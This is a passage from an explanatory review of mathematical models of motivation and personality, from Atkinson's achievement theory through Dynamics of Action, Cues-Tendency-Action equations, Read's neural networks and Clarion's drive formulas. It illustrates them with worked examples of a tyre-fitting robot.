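The other reasons might be pay or a wish to please the experimenter. If the motive to achieve is stronger than the fear, the person should choose tasks of medium difficulty. If the fear is stronger, the first term is negative and lowest at even odds, so the person should choose very easy or very hard ones. Only the difference between the motives matters, so the formula gives the same result for someone with motives of 5 and 3 as for someone with motives of 2 and 0.

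In the standard test, people throw rings at a peg and choose how far away to stand. Revelle reports that people preferred intermediate distances, but their favourite was one where they expected to succeed 30 to 40 per cent of the time, not 50. The formula gives 30 and 70 per cent chances of success the same pull, 0.21, so it can't explain why people preferred the harder throws. Slade and Rush (1991) say in *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics of Task Difficulty Choices* that there is weak support for the difference Atkinson predicted between the two kinds of people.

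The model did better in an experiment on persistence by Feather in 1961. He told people that a task was either moderately easy (*p* = 0.7) or very hard (*p* = 0.05), and they then failed at it. Failure should lower their estimate of *p*. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the product *p*(1 − *p*) rises from 0.21 to 0.25, so people who mainly want to achieve should become keener and those who mainly fear failure should want to leave. On the very hard task, *p* can only move further from even odds, so the prediction reverses. The proportions who persisted fit it well:

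| Stronger motive | Failed at the "easy" task | Failed at the "hard" task |
|---|---|---|
| To achieve | 75% | 22% |
| To avoid failure | 33% | 75% |

Ring tosses are also unlike most of life, because one throw doesn't depend on the last. Raynor proposed in 1969 that a task's pull should include the pull of everything that depends on it. Suppose a student has a 0.9 chance of passing each of three courses and must pass each to take the next. The chances of passing the first one, two and three courses are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The corresponding pulls are 0.09, 0.15 and 0.20, so the first course has a total pull of 0.44, compared with 0.09 on its own. In one study, students with a strong achievement motive averaged a grade of 3.4 in introductory psychology if the course was important to their future and 2.6 if it wasn't. In a second study, however, the averages were 3.5 and 3.4.

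### Dividing by delay

A common criticism of theories like Atkinson's, which Janson (2024), in *Only a matter of time*, repeats, is that they leave out time. Steel and König, in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, therefore combined expectancy and need theories with research on how people discount the future. A short form of their temporal motivation theory appears in *Procrastination Equation*:

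motivation = (expectancy × value) / (impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is confidence of success, value is how rewarding the task is, and delay is how far off the reward is. Impulsiveness is a trait, the person's sensitivity to immediate rewards. The short form makes motivation infinite when there is no delay, but adding 1 to the denominator prevents this.

Suppose a student has a 0.9 chance of earning a grade worth 100 for an essay, 20 days from now. If her impulsiveness is 1, the corrected equation puts her motivation to work on it at 90/21 = 4.3. A party tonight is certain to be fun and worth 10, so her motivation to go is 10 and she goes out. If there is a party every night, she will start the essay only when the grade is less than eight days away. A student with an impulsiveness of 2 will wait until it is less than four days away.

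The formula also explains why people break their own plans. A week before the party, the student's motivation is 10/8 = 1.25 for the party and 90/28 = 3.2 for the essay, so she plans to stay in and work. On the night, her motivation for the party is higher, so she goes. An agent that discounts by a fixed factor per step, as in the last section, would never reverse its preference this way, because another week's delay reduces the value of both options by the same proportion. A model of human motivation needs to include this reversal, but an engineer would probably not want a robot that abandons its plans whenever a smaller reward is close.

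Steel (2007) tested the theory by combining many earlier studies of procrastination. Task delay, unpleasant tasks, low confidence and impulsiveness consistently predicted procrastination, as the equation implies. But a formula that added these factors instead of multiplying and dividing them would have passed the same test. To test division by delay specifically, researchers would have to track people's effort as a deadline approaches and see whether it rises along the predicted curve.

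### The dynamics of action

Temporal motivation theory has no term for what a person has just done, so a second dinner is as attractive as the first unless someone manually lowers its value. Atkinson and David Birch had already addressed this in *The Dynamics of Action* (1970), which treats motivation as having inertia, like a moving body in Newton's physics. Revelle (2008) writes in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions* that "a wish persists until satisfied and a wish does not increase unless instigated".

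Each activity has a tendency *T*, which is the strength of the inclination to do it at that moment. It changes according to two rules:

d*T*/d*t* = *F* while the agent is doing something else

d*T*/d*t* = *F* − *cT* while the agent is doing it

*F* is the instigating force, which depends on the cues around the agent, such as the smell of pizza, and on how responsive the agent is to them. The number *c* is how much doing the activity satisfies the tendency, and it is smaller for eating peanuts than for eating chocolate cake. At every moment the agent does the activity with the strongest tendency.

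An unsatisfied tendency therefore grows at a constant rate. Once the agent acts on it, the tendency approaches *F*/*c*, the level at which *F* = *cT* and the two effects cancel. For achievement tasks, Atkinson and Birch made *F* equal to the achievement motive times *p*(1 − *p*), so Atkinson's old formula now gave the rate at which a tendency grows rather than its strength.

The model predicts when an agent will start an activity, how long it will continue and what it will do next, even if nothing around it changes. Suppose the tyre robot has been fitting tyres for hours, with *F* = 4 and *c* = 0.1 per minute, so its tendency to fit tyres has settled at 4/0.1 = 40. Its tendency to recharge starts at 0 and grows by *F* = 2 per minute. After 20 minutes it passes 40, and the robot leaves for the charger.

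If *c* is 0.2 for recharging, the tendency to recharge now changes by 2 − 0.2 × 40 = −6 a minute. The tendency to fit tyres grows by 4 a minute, because the robot is no longer fitting them. It immediately becomes the stronger of the two, so the robot turns round. If the robot compares the tendencies once a second, it spends one second heading for the charger and about four on tyres, then sets off for the charger again. Revelle and Condon call this "chatter", and it would stop the robot from ever reaching the charger.

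The model does divide the total time sensibly. If the robot kept switching, both tendencies would rise together until they levelled off at the sum of the two *F*/*c* values, 40 + 10 = 50. The robot would then spend 40/50 of its time on tyres and 10/50 on recharging. One hour in five at the charger could be a reasonable schedule, but not if the robot charges for only a fraction of a second at a time.

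Atkinson and Birch prevented chatter by adding time lags. Eating a pizza, for example, does not reduce the desire for pizza straight away. For the robot, delaying the satisfaction isn't enough, because the tendency to fit tyres would still grow by 4 a minute while the tendency to recharge grew by 2. The growth of the tendency it has just stopped acting on must also be delayed. If both effects are delayed by five minutes after each switch, the tendency to recharge rises from 40 to 50 during the lag while the tendency to fit tyres stays at 40. The robot then charges for just under six minutes in all. With a ten-minute lag, it charges for nearly twelve. How long the robot charges therefore depends mostly on the lag, which was added to make the theory work, and much less on *F* and *c*, which are supposed to explain its motivation.

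### Fear delays but does not prevent

Atkinson and Birch represent reluctance as a second quantity, *N*, which they call a negaction tendency. It grows with an inhibitory force *I*, such as the prospect of punishment, and resisting it wears it down at a rate *r*:

d*N*/d*t* = *I* − *rN*

The agent acts on the difference, *T* − *N*. Resisting an activity takes effort even when the agent isn't doing it, so *N* always levels off, at *I*/*r*. *T* has no such limit until the agent acts. If the charger were beside a furnace and the robot's reluctance to go there had settled at 30, its tendency to recharge would have to reach 70 instead of 40. The robot would still leave, but after 35 minutes instead of 20.

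This may fairly describe an anxious student who puts off a test paper but is fine after starting. Revelle accordingly predicts that anxiety should impair performance at the beginning of a task but not later. The theory would be a dangerous basis for a safety rule. Slade and Rush point out that in this theory no inhibitory force, however strong, can permanently suppress an activity that something keeps instigating. A robot that must never enter a room with people in it needs a prohibition that holds no matter how often the robot is prompted to enter.

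Inertia also helped to reconcile Atkinson's model with the work of Edwin Locke, who held that people try harder the harder the goal. Revelle and Michaels suggested in 1976 that success satisfies a tendency but failure does not, so the motivation from a failed attempt carries over to the next. If all of it carries over, someone who has just failed once tries twice as hard, and someone who has failed twice in a row tries three times as hard. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to succeed. Over many attempts, average effort is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) × 1/*p*, which is just 1 − *p*:

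| Chance of success | Effort on a single attempt | Average effort over many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The middle column shows Atkinson's curve and the last shows Locke's straight line. Revelle notes that most of Locke's tasks did involve repeated attempts. He expects effort to stop rising when a task is extremely hard, as it would if people lost some motivation between attempts.

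### Few tests, with mixed results

Revelle calls the Dynamics of Action "a theory before its time" because few psychologists in the 1970s could work with differential equations or simulate them on a computer. The theory also needed extra parameters for its lags and a separate rule for choosing the strongest tendency. Revelle's later version gives actions inertia too, and removes the lags. Researchers got simulations to work, but few wanted to compare them with human behaviour. Revelle and Condon call Virginia Blankenship's 1987 study of achievement an important exception.

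Blankenship had earlier worked with Julius Kuhl on a simulation that yielded three predictions. People whose achievement motive outweighs their fear of failure should start with harder tasks than other people. Both groups should move to harder tasks over time, and the first group should do so faster. When Kuhl and Blankenship tested these predictions on people in 1979, both groups did move to harder tasks, but at almost the same rate.

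Slade and Rush tested the same predictions on students who watched aircraft dials on a computer screen and had to press a key when a reading became abnormal. The students chose one of five difficulty levels 13 times, with lower altitudes allowing less time to respond. Slade and Rush set the time limits so that each student had an even chance of success at the middle level.

Achievers and fearful students began at the same difficulty level, 2.73 out of 5, so the first prediction failed. By their fourth choice both groups had moved up, to 3.67 and 3.63, as the theory predicts. Then they levelled off and later drifted back towards easier tasks. The achievers moved up no faster at the start, but their choices rose more over the whole session because they ended higher, at 3.59 against 3.22.

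Slade and Rush suggest adding a third tendency to the theory, perhaps for fatigue or boredom, to explain the drift back, though they call this speculative. Most of the students were occasionally interrupted to answer questions, and among these the two groups chose almost equally hard tasks on average. Among the 18 who worked without interruption, the achievers averaged 4.03 and the others 2.72. The sample is small, but if the result holds, a motive measured in a quiet laboratory may predict little about how someone behaves in a busy office.

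Measuring the motives was difficult too. Slade and Rush used two questionnaires for the achievement motive, and 35 of the 162 students fell into different groups depending on the questionnaire. Earlier researchers showed people ambiguous pictures and scored the stories they wrote for signs of a motive. David McClelland, who developed this method for achievement, distrusted what people said about themselves. Revelle traces that distrust to McClelland's father, a Presbyterian minister whose parishioners regretted getting drunk every week but kept doing it.

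*The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives* (Schultheiss, Liening and Schad, 2008) describes how the Dynamics of Action was used to defend measuring motives through picture stories. A person's score on one picture is a weak predictor of their score on the next, which would normally suggest a poor test. Atkinson replied that writing one story about achievement partly satisfies the motive, so the next story should contain less about achievement. Reuman tested this on 61 male students in 1982. As he had predicted from the theory, the achievement score correlated more strongly with the number of arithmetic problems attempted among students whose scores varied a lot from story to story (0.62) than among those with steadier scores (0.20).

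A much larger study by Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens in 2002 found evidence against it. They compared several models of how people write such stories and found no sign that expressing a motive in one story changed the chance of expressing it in the next. Models in which each story depended only on the person's motive and the picture's appeal were simpler and fit better. Schultheiss and colleagues add that pictures with the same average score need not appeal equally to each person, just as equal sales of vanilla and chocolate ice cream don't mean that every customer likes both.

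They also doubt the assumption that acting on a motive reduces it. A full meal reduces hunger, but a single salted peanut can make someone want more. In Atkinson and Birch's equation, *c* would have to be negative for this to happen. The tendency to eat peanuts would then grow faster the longer the person ate, and would never level off. To explain why the person stops, the theory would need another equation for how *c* changes as they eat.

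## How has personality been put into formal models?

Atkinson and Birch's equations describe how one person's tendencies rise and fall over time. Most personality psychologists have instead studied how people differ from each other, and their main equation has no term for time. Some researchers now try to explain both in a single model, usually by treating a trait as a setting in a motivational system. If they are right, an engineer could give a robot a personality by adjusting its motives, without a separate theory of personality.

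### Five traits and a weighted sum

The Big Five are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a proneness to anxiety and other bad moods. Psychologists arrived at them by asking many people to describe themselves on many test items, then looking for a few dimensions that could account for the correlations between the answers. The model behind this method, factor analysis, treats each answer as a weighted sum of the person's traits plus an error:

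*x* = *λ*₁*f*₁ + *λ*₂*f*₂ + *λ*₃*f*₃ + *λ*₄*f*₄ + *λ*₅*f*₅ + *e*

Here *x* is the person's answer to one item, and *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the person's levels on the five traits. The weights *λ*₁ to *λ*₅, known as loadings, show how strongly the answer depends on each trait. They differ between items but are the same for everyone. The error *e* covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question.

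Suppose the item "I start conversations" has a loading of 0.7 on extraversion, −0.2 on neuroticism and 0 on the other traits, and all scores are in standard deviations from the average. Someone with an extraversion of 1.5 and a neuroticism of 0.5 should then score 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.95 on the item, plus or minus the error.

Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so psychologists estimate the loadings from the correlations. If two items have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on extraversion and depend on no other trait, their answers should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations in the data. The data don't determine how many traits there are. Revelle and Condon point out that psychologists can organise the same differences into more or fewer than five dimensions, and that many of the rival models describe the same thing at a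 higher or lower level.

### What a trait score leaves out

In this equation, a person's extraversion is the same on Monday morning as on Saturday night. The score describes a person's average behaviour, and very different sequences of behaviour can have the same average. Suppose one student talks for three hours and then keeps quiet for three, while another alternates between talking and silence every hour. Both talk half the time. If talking counts as 1 and silence as 0, the average squared change from one hour to the next is 0.2 for the first student and 1 for the second. Unlike the average, this measure helps predict whether a student who is talking now will still be talking in an hour.

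As with the twenty charging robots, a correlation between people can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each of them. Revelle and Condon's example is alcohol. Drinking makes a person think less well, but people with higher cognitive ability drink more. A survey that tests everybody once mixes the two relationships according to the formula

*r* = *η*ₓ(within) *η*ᵧ(within) *r*(within) + *η*ₓ(between) *η*ᵧ(between) *r*(between)

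where each *η* is the correlation of the data on one variable with its within-person or between-person part. Suppose the within-person *η*s are both 0.6 and the between-person ones both 0.8. If drinking and thinking correlate at −0.5 within people and 0.3 between them, the survey will find a correlation of 0.36 × (−0.5) + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.01. Its author might conclude that alcohol has nothing to do with thinking, which is wrong at both levels.

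People also differ in how their own states vary together. In a study that Revelle and Condon cite, some people's good and bad feelings reliably rose together over time, other people's moved in opposite directions, and for others the two were unrelated. These patterns were stable individual differences, but they were not associated with neuroticism, extraversion, sociability or impulsivity.

The structure changes again when people sort themselves into groups. Revelle and Condon found that cognitive ability was independent of extraversion and agreeableness among individuals. But when they averaged the scores within each of 91 college majors, majors with higher average ability were markedly lower in average extraversion and agreeableness, with correlations of around −0.7. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the pattern across majors that more able individuals tend to be less agreeable.

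Trait scores may still be a reasonable guide to average behaviour, which is what matters to a company hiring sales staff who will talk to customers over several years. To predict what one of those staff will do next, the company would need a model of how behaviour changes.

### Traits as rates of change

Revelle and Condon use such a model, the Cues-Tendency-Action model, which Revelle derived from the Dynamics of Action in 1986. It has two equations:

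d*t* = *Sc* − *Ca*

d*a* = *Et* − *Ia*

Some of these letters had different meanings in the last section. Here *c* is a list of the cues in the agent's surroundings, *t* is a list of its tendencies (its desires to do various things), and *a* is a list of the strengths of its actions. The first equation describes how the tendencies change from one moment to the next, and the second describes how the actions change. The capital letters are matrices, or tables of connection strengths. Revelle and Condon's usual example is pizza.

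| Matrix | What it connects | An entry in the table |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, stimulation | Cues to tendencies | How much the smell of pizza increases the desire to eat it |
| *E*, excitation | Tendencies to actions | How readily that desire turns into eating |
| *C*, consummation | Actions to tendencies | How much eating reduces the desire |
| *I*, inhibition | Actions to actions | How much talking suppresses eating |

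Because these are full tables, the smell of pizza can also increase the desire for a drink. The diagonal entries of *I* represent an action's effect on itself, which Revelle and Condon interpret as the cost of doing it.

With one cue, one tendency and one action, each matrix is a single number. Let *c*, *S*, *E* and *I* all be 1 and *C* be 0.5, and start with no desire and no action. If we update both equations once per unit of time, the strength of the action goes 0, 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.25 and then settles at 2. At that level, the cue adds to the desire as fast as the action reduces it, so *Sc* = *Ca* and *a* = 1/0.5 = 2. For someone with an *S* of 2, the same cue produces an action that settles at 4.

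On this account, a trait is a sensitivity. An extravert starts talking soon after other people appear and keeps going for longer. A person high in trait anxiety becomes anxious faster, in more situations, and takes longer to calm down. A conscientious person is slow to start inappropriate behaviour and persists in appropriate behaviour. The matrices remain constant while the person's feelings and actions change all the time.

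The model's parameters can be hard to recover from behaviour. Since *S* and *c* appear only as a product, doubling the cue has the same effect as doubling the person's sensitivity to it, and an observer would have to measure the cue independently to tell them apart. Halving *C*, so that acting satisfies the desire less, makes the action settle at 4, just as doubling *S* does, but the action starts more slowly. After two steps it has a strength of 2 if *S* was doubled and only 1 if *C* was halved. A psychologist could therefore distinguish these two cases by recording when people started to act, but not by recording only averages.

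This model also has no set point, unlike a thermostat or the homeostatic agents of Keramati and Gutkin. Eating stabilises at whatever level balances stimulation and satisfaction. Revelle and Condon cite the example of rats that gained weight when food was free and unlimited, and ate less when they had to work for it or when it tasted worse.

### How one action replaces another

The newer model does not need the time lags or the separate choice rule of the Dynamics of Action, because its actions, as well as its tendencies, have inertia. An action's strength takes time to build up and decline, and incompatible actions inhibit each other.

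Suppose the tyre robot is fitting tyres with a strength of 100, and that fitting tyres inhibits charging one for one. With *E* at 1, charging can't begin until the tendency to charge exceeds 100. Once charging begins, it inhibits tyre-fitting, which then inhibits charging less, so charging grows faster until the switch is complete. The robot can return to fitting tyres only when its tendency to do so exceeds the strength that charging has built up, which takes time. It therefore stays at the charger even though the model has no lag or rule for picking a winner.

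The two equations are not quite enough. If the strength of an inhibited action could fall to −50, it would boost whatever was inhibiting it, since subtracting a negative number adds to the total, and the two strengths would grow without limit in opposite directions. A program therefore has to keep strengths from falling below zero, which is a small addition compared with the old lags.

Animals face such conflicts too. Newts mate under water but breathe at the surface, and Revelle and Condon report that each mating lasts longer when the air contains more oxygen.

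Revelle and Condon simulated four-person conversations, in which people have to take turns talking. The cue that prompted each person's desire to talk was weak for introverts and strong for extraverts.

| Group | Cue strengths | Share of the time each person talked |
|---|---|---|
| Four introverts | 0.95 to 1.10 | 24 to 27% |
| Four extraverts | 3.95 to 4.10 | 24 to 26% |
| Two introverts and two extraverts | 0.95 and 1.00; 4.05 and 4.10 | 11 and 13%; 37 and 38% |
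| A full range | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 17, 21, 28 and 34% |

In the simulation, the most introverted person talked 24 per cent of the time among other introverts and 11 per cent when two extraverts were present, with no change in any setting. A trait score alone would not predict this. Revelle and Condon cite a 1974 study of real conversations that supports the simulation's prediction. They also state that the introverts in the mixed group talked with the same intensity as before, but in their own figures the average intensity roughly doubles, from about 80 to about 160. They varied the cues and kept *S* fixed, so the simulation illustrates differences in sensitivity only because the two are interchangeable in the equation.

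### Approach, avoidance and conflict

Several models divide motivation into a system that responds to rewards and one that responds to threats, because people can react differently to the same situation. An extravert may see a stranger at a party as a chance of good company, while an anxious person may see a risk of rejection. Much of this modeling draws on reinforcement sensitivity theory, which Jeffrey Gray developed from research on fear and anxiety in animals. A later version of the theory adds a third system, which responds to conflicts between goals.

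*Modeling Personality and Individual Differences* (Fua, Revelle and Ortony, 2010) combined this theory with the Cues-Tendency-Action equations in a prototype with animated characters. A yellow child can see a red child, a ball and a parent. The program represents each as a name, an action and a distance, so "red child, play, 2.3" means the red child is playing 2.3 units away. The red child could be both a playmate and a bully, and he is less threatening when he is farther away.

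The yellow child's sensitivities to reward and punishment affect how fast his tendencies to approach and avoid grow. His sensitivity to conflict is a threshold. If both tendencies have reached about 5 and his threshold is 4, he experiences a conflict, stops and looks for more information. If his threshold is 8, he follows the stronger tendency. Fua and colleagues therefore distinguish indecision from fear, which many theories of motivation treat together. For example, after a bad meal, a diner who fears confrontation leaves the restaurant, while one who is sensitive to conflict stays and debates whether to complain.

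Stephen Read and his colleagues built the most developed model of this kind. It is a neural network, a set of simple units that pass activation to each other along weighted links. The version in *A Neural Network Model of the Structure and Dynamics of Human Personality* (Read, Monroe et al., 2010) has an approach system, an avoidance system and a more general system of constraint. The approach system contains specific motives such as friendship, dominance and mating, and the avoidance system contains motives such as avoiding injury or rejection. In this model, traits are differences in how sensitive the systems are, how active each motive is at rest, and how strongly motives inhibit each other.

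*The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model* (Read, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains how the network gets from a situation to an action. One layer of units represents the surroundings and another the state of the body. For each motive, the network multiplies the two together to get the degree of wanting. If the smell of pizza has a strength of 0.9 and hunger is 0.8, wanting is 0.72. After a large dinner, hunger might be 0.1 and wanting only 0.09. The motives in each system compete, and the winners activate possible behaviours, which also compete. The winning behaviour then changes the surroundings or the body, which changes the input for the next step. An extravert who has been at a party for hours may therefore look for some privacy.

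Read and colleagues multiply bodily need by cues such as the smell of food. This gives bodily need more influence than it has in Revelle and Condon's equations, where the smell increases desire at the same rate however full the person is. With multiplication alone, a starving person in an empty room would want nothing, so Read and colleagues added a direct link from bodily needs to searching.

In their simulations, stronger inhibition between motives made the network switch goals less often, which they regard as an automatic form of self-control. The same simulated individual behaved very differently from one situation to the next, as people do. When they simulated many individuals with different settings, factor analysis of the behaviour produced something like the Big Five.

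The last result is important because it connects the two kinds of model. A model that starts with differences in motives can produce, through behaviour over time, the traits that test-makers find. But Read and colleagues drew on research into the structure of traits to decide how to group the motives. A network that groups sociable and ambitious motives in one system, with a shared sensitivity, will tend to produce individuals who are high or low on all of them. The result therefore shows that such a system can produce the traits, but not that people have one. A stronger test would be to estimate the model's settings for real people from their behaviour in one set of situations and predict what they do in another. *A runnable neural network model of the structure and dynamics of human personality*, which presents a more recent version, places simulated individuals in varied virtual environments,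 which at least extends the range of situations.

### Should the model be a whole mind?

Read's network has only a simple stand-in for planning, and Revelle and Condon's equations have none. Ron Sun and Nicholas Wilson think this is the wrong way to model personality. Their paper *A model of personality should be a cognitive architecture itself* (2014) builds on Sun's own Clarion. A cognitive architecture is a computer model of a whole mind, and Clarion has four parts. One deals with action, one with knowledge that doesn't directly lead to action, and one with motivation, while the last monitors and regulates the others (Sun, Wilson and Lynch, 2016, in *Emotion*).

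If the thesis is right, two copies of Clarion with different settings should differ in what they notice, remember, decide and do, and their personalities would be the pattern in all those differences rather than a separate module. A single architecture is useful here because we call someone conscientious based on how they behave across tasks, such as revising for exams, answering letters and looking after a borrowed bicycle. If psychologists wrote a separate model for each task, they would have to add the connection between the tasks by hand. In a single architecture, the same setting has to work for all of them, so a failure in any one counts against it.

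But this also makes the model harder to test. An architecture contains hundreds of decisions about memory and learning that have nothing to do with personality, and any of them could be why a simulation succeeds, as Roberts and Beal warned about ad hoc residuals. If the simulated student revises late, the cause might be a low concern for achievement or an arbitrary rule about how fast memories fade.

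Fua and colleagues make a more modest proposal. They say the builders of well-known architectures such as ACT-R and Soar have made little effort to include individual differences, and they propose adding these as settings that affect processing at every level. Someone highly sensitive to reward would react faster to a treat, form rewarding habits more easily and value ambitious goals. They expect the relative sizes of a person's sensitivities to be the same at all these levels. One could test this by checking whether people who flinch easily are also more cautious when planning their pensions.

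Under Sun and Wilson's thesis, a complete working agent will have some personality whether or not anybody designed one, because it is already an architecture. In *Potential of full human–machine symbiosis through truly intelligent cognitive systems*, Sun (2017) makes the much stronger demand that machines display human-like motivation, emotion and personality. The thesis implies only that someone who wants a particular personality has to look for it throughout the system.

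### More motives than approach and avoidance

In *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, the psychologist Del Giudice seeks a model that covers more than a pair of systems but less than a whole mind. He agrees that personality arises from motivational processes, but considers existing accounts of those processes "unsystematic and/or severely restricted". He includes reinforcement sensitivity theory, Read's networks and the Cues-Tendency-Action model in this criticism. His alternative, the General Architecture of Motivation, is meant to apply to most vertebrates, including people.

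One model has two "engines". The first is a set of motivational systems that evolved to serve biological ends, such as safety, status, mating and the care of offspring. An animal doesn't need to represent these ends, just as it can stop eating when full without knowing about calories. The second is a general system for pursuing instrumental goals. It starts with no goals of its own, keeps a list of the current ones, arranges them from general ("get some food") to specific ("catch a fish") and monitors progress.

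Emotions connect the two engines. Suppose a climber heading for a summit sees a storm coming. Her safety system triggers fear, which adds an urgent but vague goal of getting out of danger. The second engine drops the goal of reaching the summit and turns the vague goal into a specific one, reaching the hut below. When she gets there, relief ends the goal. If she gets lost on the way, her frustration comes from the second engine, because it concerns how the pursuit is going and would be much the same whatever her goal.

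The other two parts are moods and the mechanisms for approach and avoidance. Moods combine information about recent successes and failures with the state of the body, and adjust many systems at once. A run of failed climbs might leave the climber less interested in both climbing and seeing friends.

Del Giudice puts approach and avoidance last in the chain, as outputs that any motive can use, whereas in Read's network they are the two main categories of motive. The climber's concern for safety, for example, makes her both avoid the ridge and approach the hut. If Del Giudice is right, a single sensitivity to threat would describe her poorly, because fear of storms and fear of rejection belong to different systems and could vary independently. McNaughton and Corr (2014), in *Approach, avoidance, and their conflict*, also think that before looking in the brain for traits linked to global approach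 and avoidance systems, psychologists should ask why such traits would exist.

His criticism applies differently to the models he names. Revelle and Condon's lists of tendencies can be any length, so their equations don't restrict an agent to two motives. But the equations don't specify which tendencies people have. Del Giudice outlines such an account, though it is less exact than the equations. He describes the mechanisms by function, calls the architecture a heuristic framework with some speculative assumptions, and acknowledges that it doesn't immediately translate into usable models of personality.

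He also deliberately leaves out perception, attention, movement control and action selection. The second engine picks the most urgent specific goal and passes it on. A separate process must then determine how to achieve it, perhaps through an innate routine, a habit, a search through possible actions or some mixture of these. The architecture can therefore explain why the climber wants to reach the hut, but not whether she takes the long path or the steep one. Someone programming a robot from it would have to invent that part, along with the numbers for how strongly each emotion changes each goal. Revelle and Condon's equations do select an action, but a programmer would have to fill in their matrices. One could try to combine the two by using Del Giudice's systems as the list of tendencies, though only his goals form a hierarchy.

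### Is personality anything more than motivation?

All these models attribute much of personality to the settings of a motivational system. The idea is attractive because it would explain why a person behaves similarly in very different situations. For example, someone who needs a lot of company will look for it at work, on holiday and in hospital. It also connects personality to settings that an engineer can adjust.

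Abilities are the most obvious difficulty. Revelle and Condon distinguish temperament (what you usually do) from ability (what you can do) and interests (what you like to do). Ability is at least as stable as most traits. In one study, test scores at age 11 correlated at 0.67 with scores 79 years later. If two people equally want to be amusing but only one is quick-witted enough, their friends will notice a lasting difference in their behavior.

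Excluding wit from personality because it is a talent is partly a convention. Revelle and Condon report that personality researchers studied ability, temperament and interests together until the mid-1950s, after which American psychologists tended to concentrate on temperament. If personality is the stable pattern in how agents behave differently from one another, an ability that affects behavior contributes to it.

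Motivation and temperament are also hard to separate from ability in practice. Rats that get no reward take far longer to run a maze than rewarded rats with the same number of learning trials, so a slow rat may lack interest rather than knowledge. Caffeine in the morning impaired complex reasoning in less impulsive people and improved it in more impulsive people, and in the evening the effects reversed. A researcher who tests people at only one time of day could easily mistake a difference in temperament for a difference in ability.

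Beliefs create a different difficulty. Suppose two people want company equally, but one has learned that parties lead to friendship and the other that they lead to humiliation, so one goes out and the other stays at home. Read and colleagues can represent this by giving the two people's networks different links between the sight of a party and the rewards or punishments it predicts. These links behave like beliefs, although they feed into the motivational system and might be counted among its settings. If the second person learns that only old friends will be there, she should stop expecting humiliation, and she will go to the party because she wants company.

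Some researchers think beliefs of this kind are central when personality causes serious problems. *Personality Disorders as Relational Disorders* describes simulations in which such problems come from faults in how people infer their own and other people's mental states. Such a model must represent other minds, which a list of sensitivities does not do. The review *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Cognitive Appraisals Leading to Emotions* links traits not only to desires but also to habitual ways of interpreting events and to which memories come to mind easily. Neuroticism, for example, goes with strong networks of negative memories.

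Habits are the clearest exception. A rat that has pressed a lever for food often enough may keep pressing it after a full meal, even though it no longer wants the food. Damage to the putamen, a part of the brain, abolishes the habit and makes the rat's behaviour depend on its goals again. Read and colleagues therefore included a link from the surroundings to behaviour that bypasses the motivational system. Two individuals with identical motives could behave differently for years because they had formed different habits, and changing the strength of a motive would not change a habit that no longer depends on it.

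Motives may still have produced the habit. The rat learned to press because it was hungry. Revelle and Condon argue that small differences in ability and temperament lead people to find different activities rewarding, and so to develop different skills and interests over the years. Motives like these explain how the habit began, but someone who wants to change it has to deal with what controls it now.

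The reduction also becomes true by definition if every connection in the agent counts as a motivational setting. Revelle and Condon's matrix *E*, which turns desires into actions, could then include skill, confidence and routine as well as motivation. But a builder who wanted a bolder robot would still have to find out which of these to change. One way to start is with a test like the rat experiment. If one of the tyre robots always leaves early for the charger, the staff could charge its battery fully just before its usual time and see whether it goes anyway.

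## What happened when agents were built with drives?

Charging a robot's battery and watching where it goes can show whether one habit depends on a drive. Researchers who build whole agents around drives have the harder job of showing that the drives make the agent better at something. Engineers usually test a component by removing it and repeating the task. If a simpler program does just as well, the agent did not need its drives for that task.

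### From a drive to an act in Clarion

Ron Sun's Clarion keeps drives and goals separate. Neural networks compute the drives, several of which can be active at once, and the agent has no direct access to how they arise. A goal is explicit, such as "find food", and the agent pursues one at a time. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of slides about Clarion, give this formula for a drive:

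drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is how far the need is from being satisfied, and the stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to that need. The gain sets how responsive the agent is, and the baseline is what remains when everything else is zero.

Suppose the tyre robot has a charge deficit of 0.6, and a charger some way off gives a stimulus of 0.5. With a gain of 1 and a baseline of 0.1, its hunger is 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. A bare wheel right in front of it gives a stimulus of 0.8, and its achievement deficit is 0.5, so its achievement drive is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

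Each drive then supports the goals that would serve it:

goal strength = Σ (relevance of the goal to the drive × drive strength)

If each drive supports only one goal, with a relevance of 1, recharging has a strength of 0.4 and fitting a tyre has 0.5. Clarion does not simply pick the stronger goal. It draws one at random, as Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, describe, with probabilities

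*P*(*g*) = exp(*S*(*g*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*S*(*i*)/*τ*)

where *S*(*g*) is the strength of goal *g*, the sum runs over all the goals, and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The temperature *τ* sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of recharging is *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + *e*⁵) = 54.6/203.0, or about 27 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it would be 48 per cent, and at 0.01 the robot would choose to recharge about once in 22,000 draws. Two robots with identical drives could therefore seem to have very different personalities, one erratic and the other single-minded.

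A goal can win by serving several drives, because their support is added together. Suppose the robot also has a self-preservation drive of 0.2, and sitting at the charger lets its motors cool, which has a relevance of 0.8 to that drive. Recharging then has a strength of 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the robot chooses it 65 per cent of the time. Wilson and colleagues prefer this kind of voting to a rule under which only the strongest drive counts. Under that rule the robot would go on fitting tyres, because achievement is still its strongest drive.

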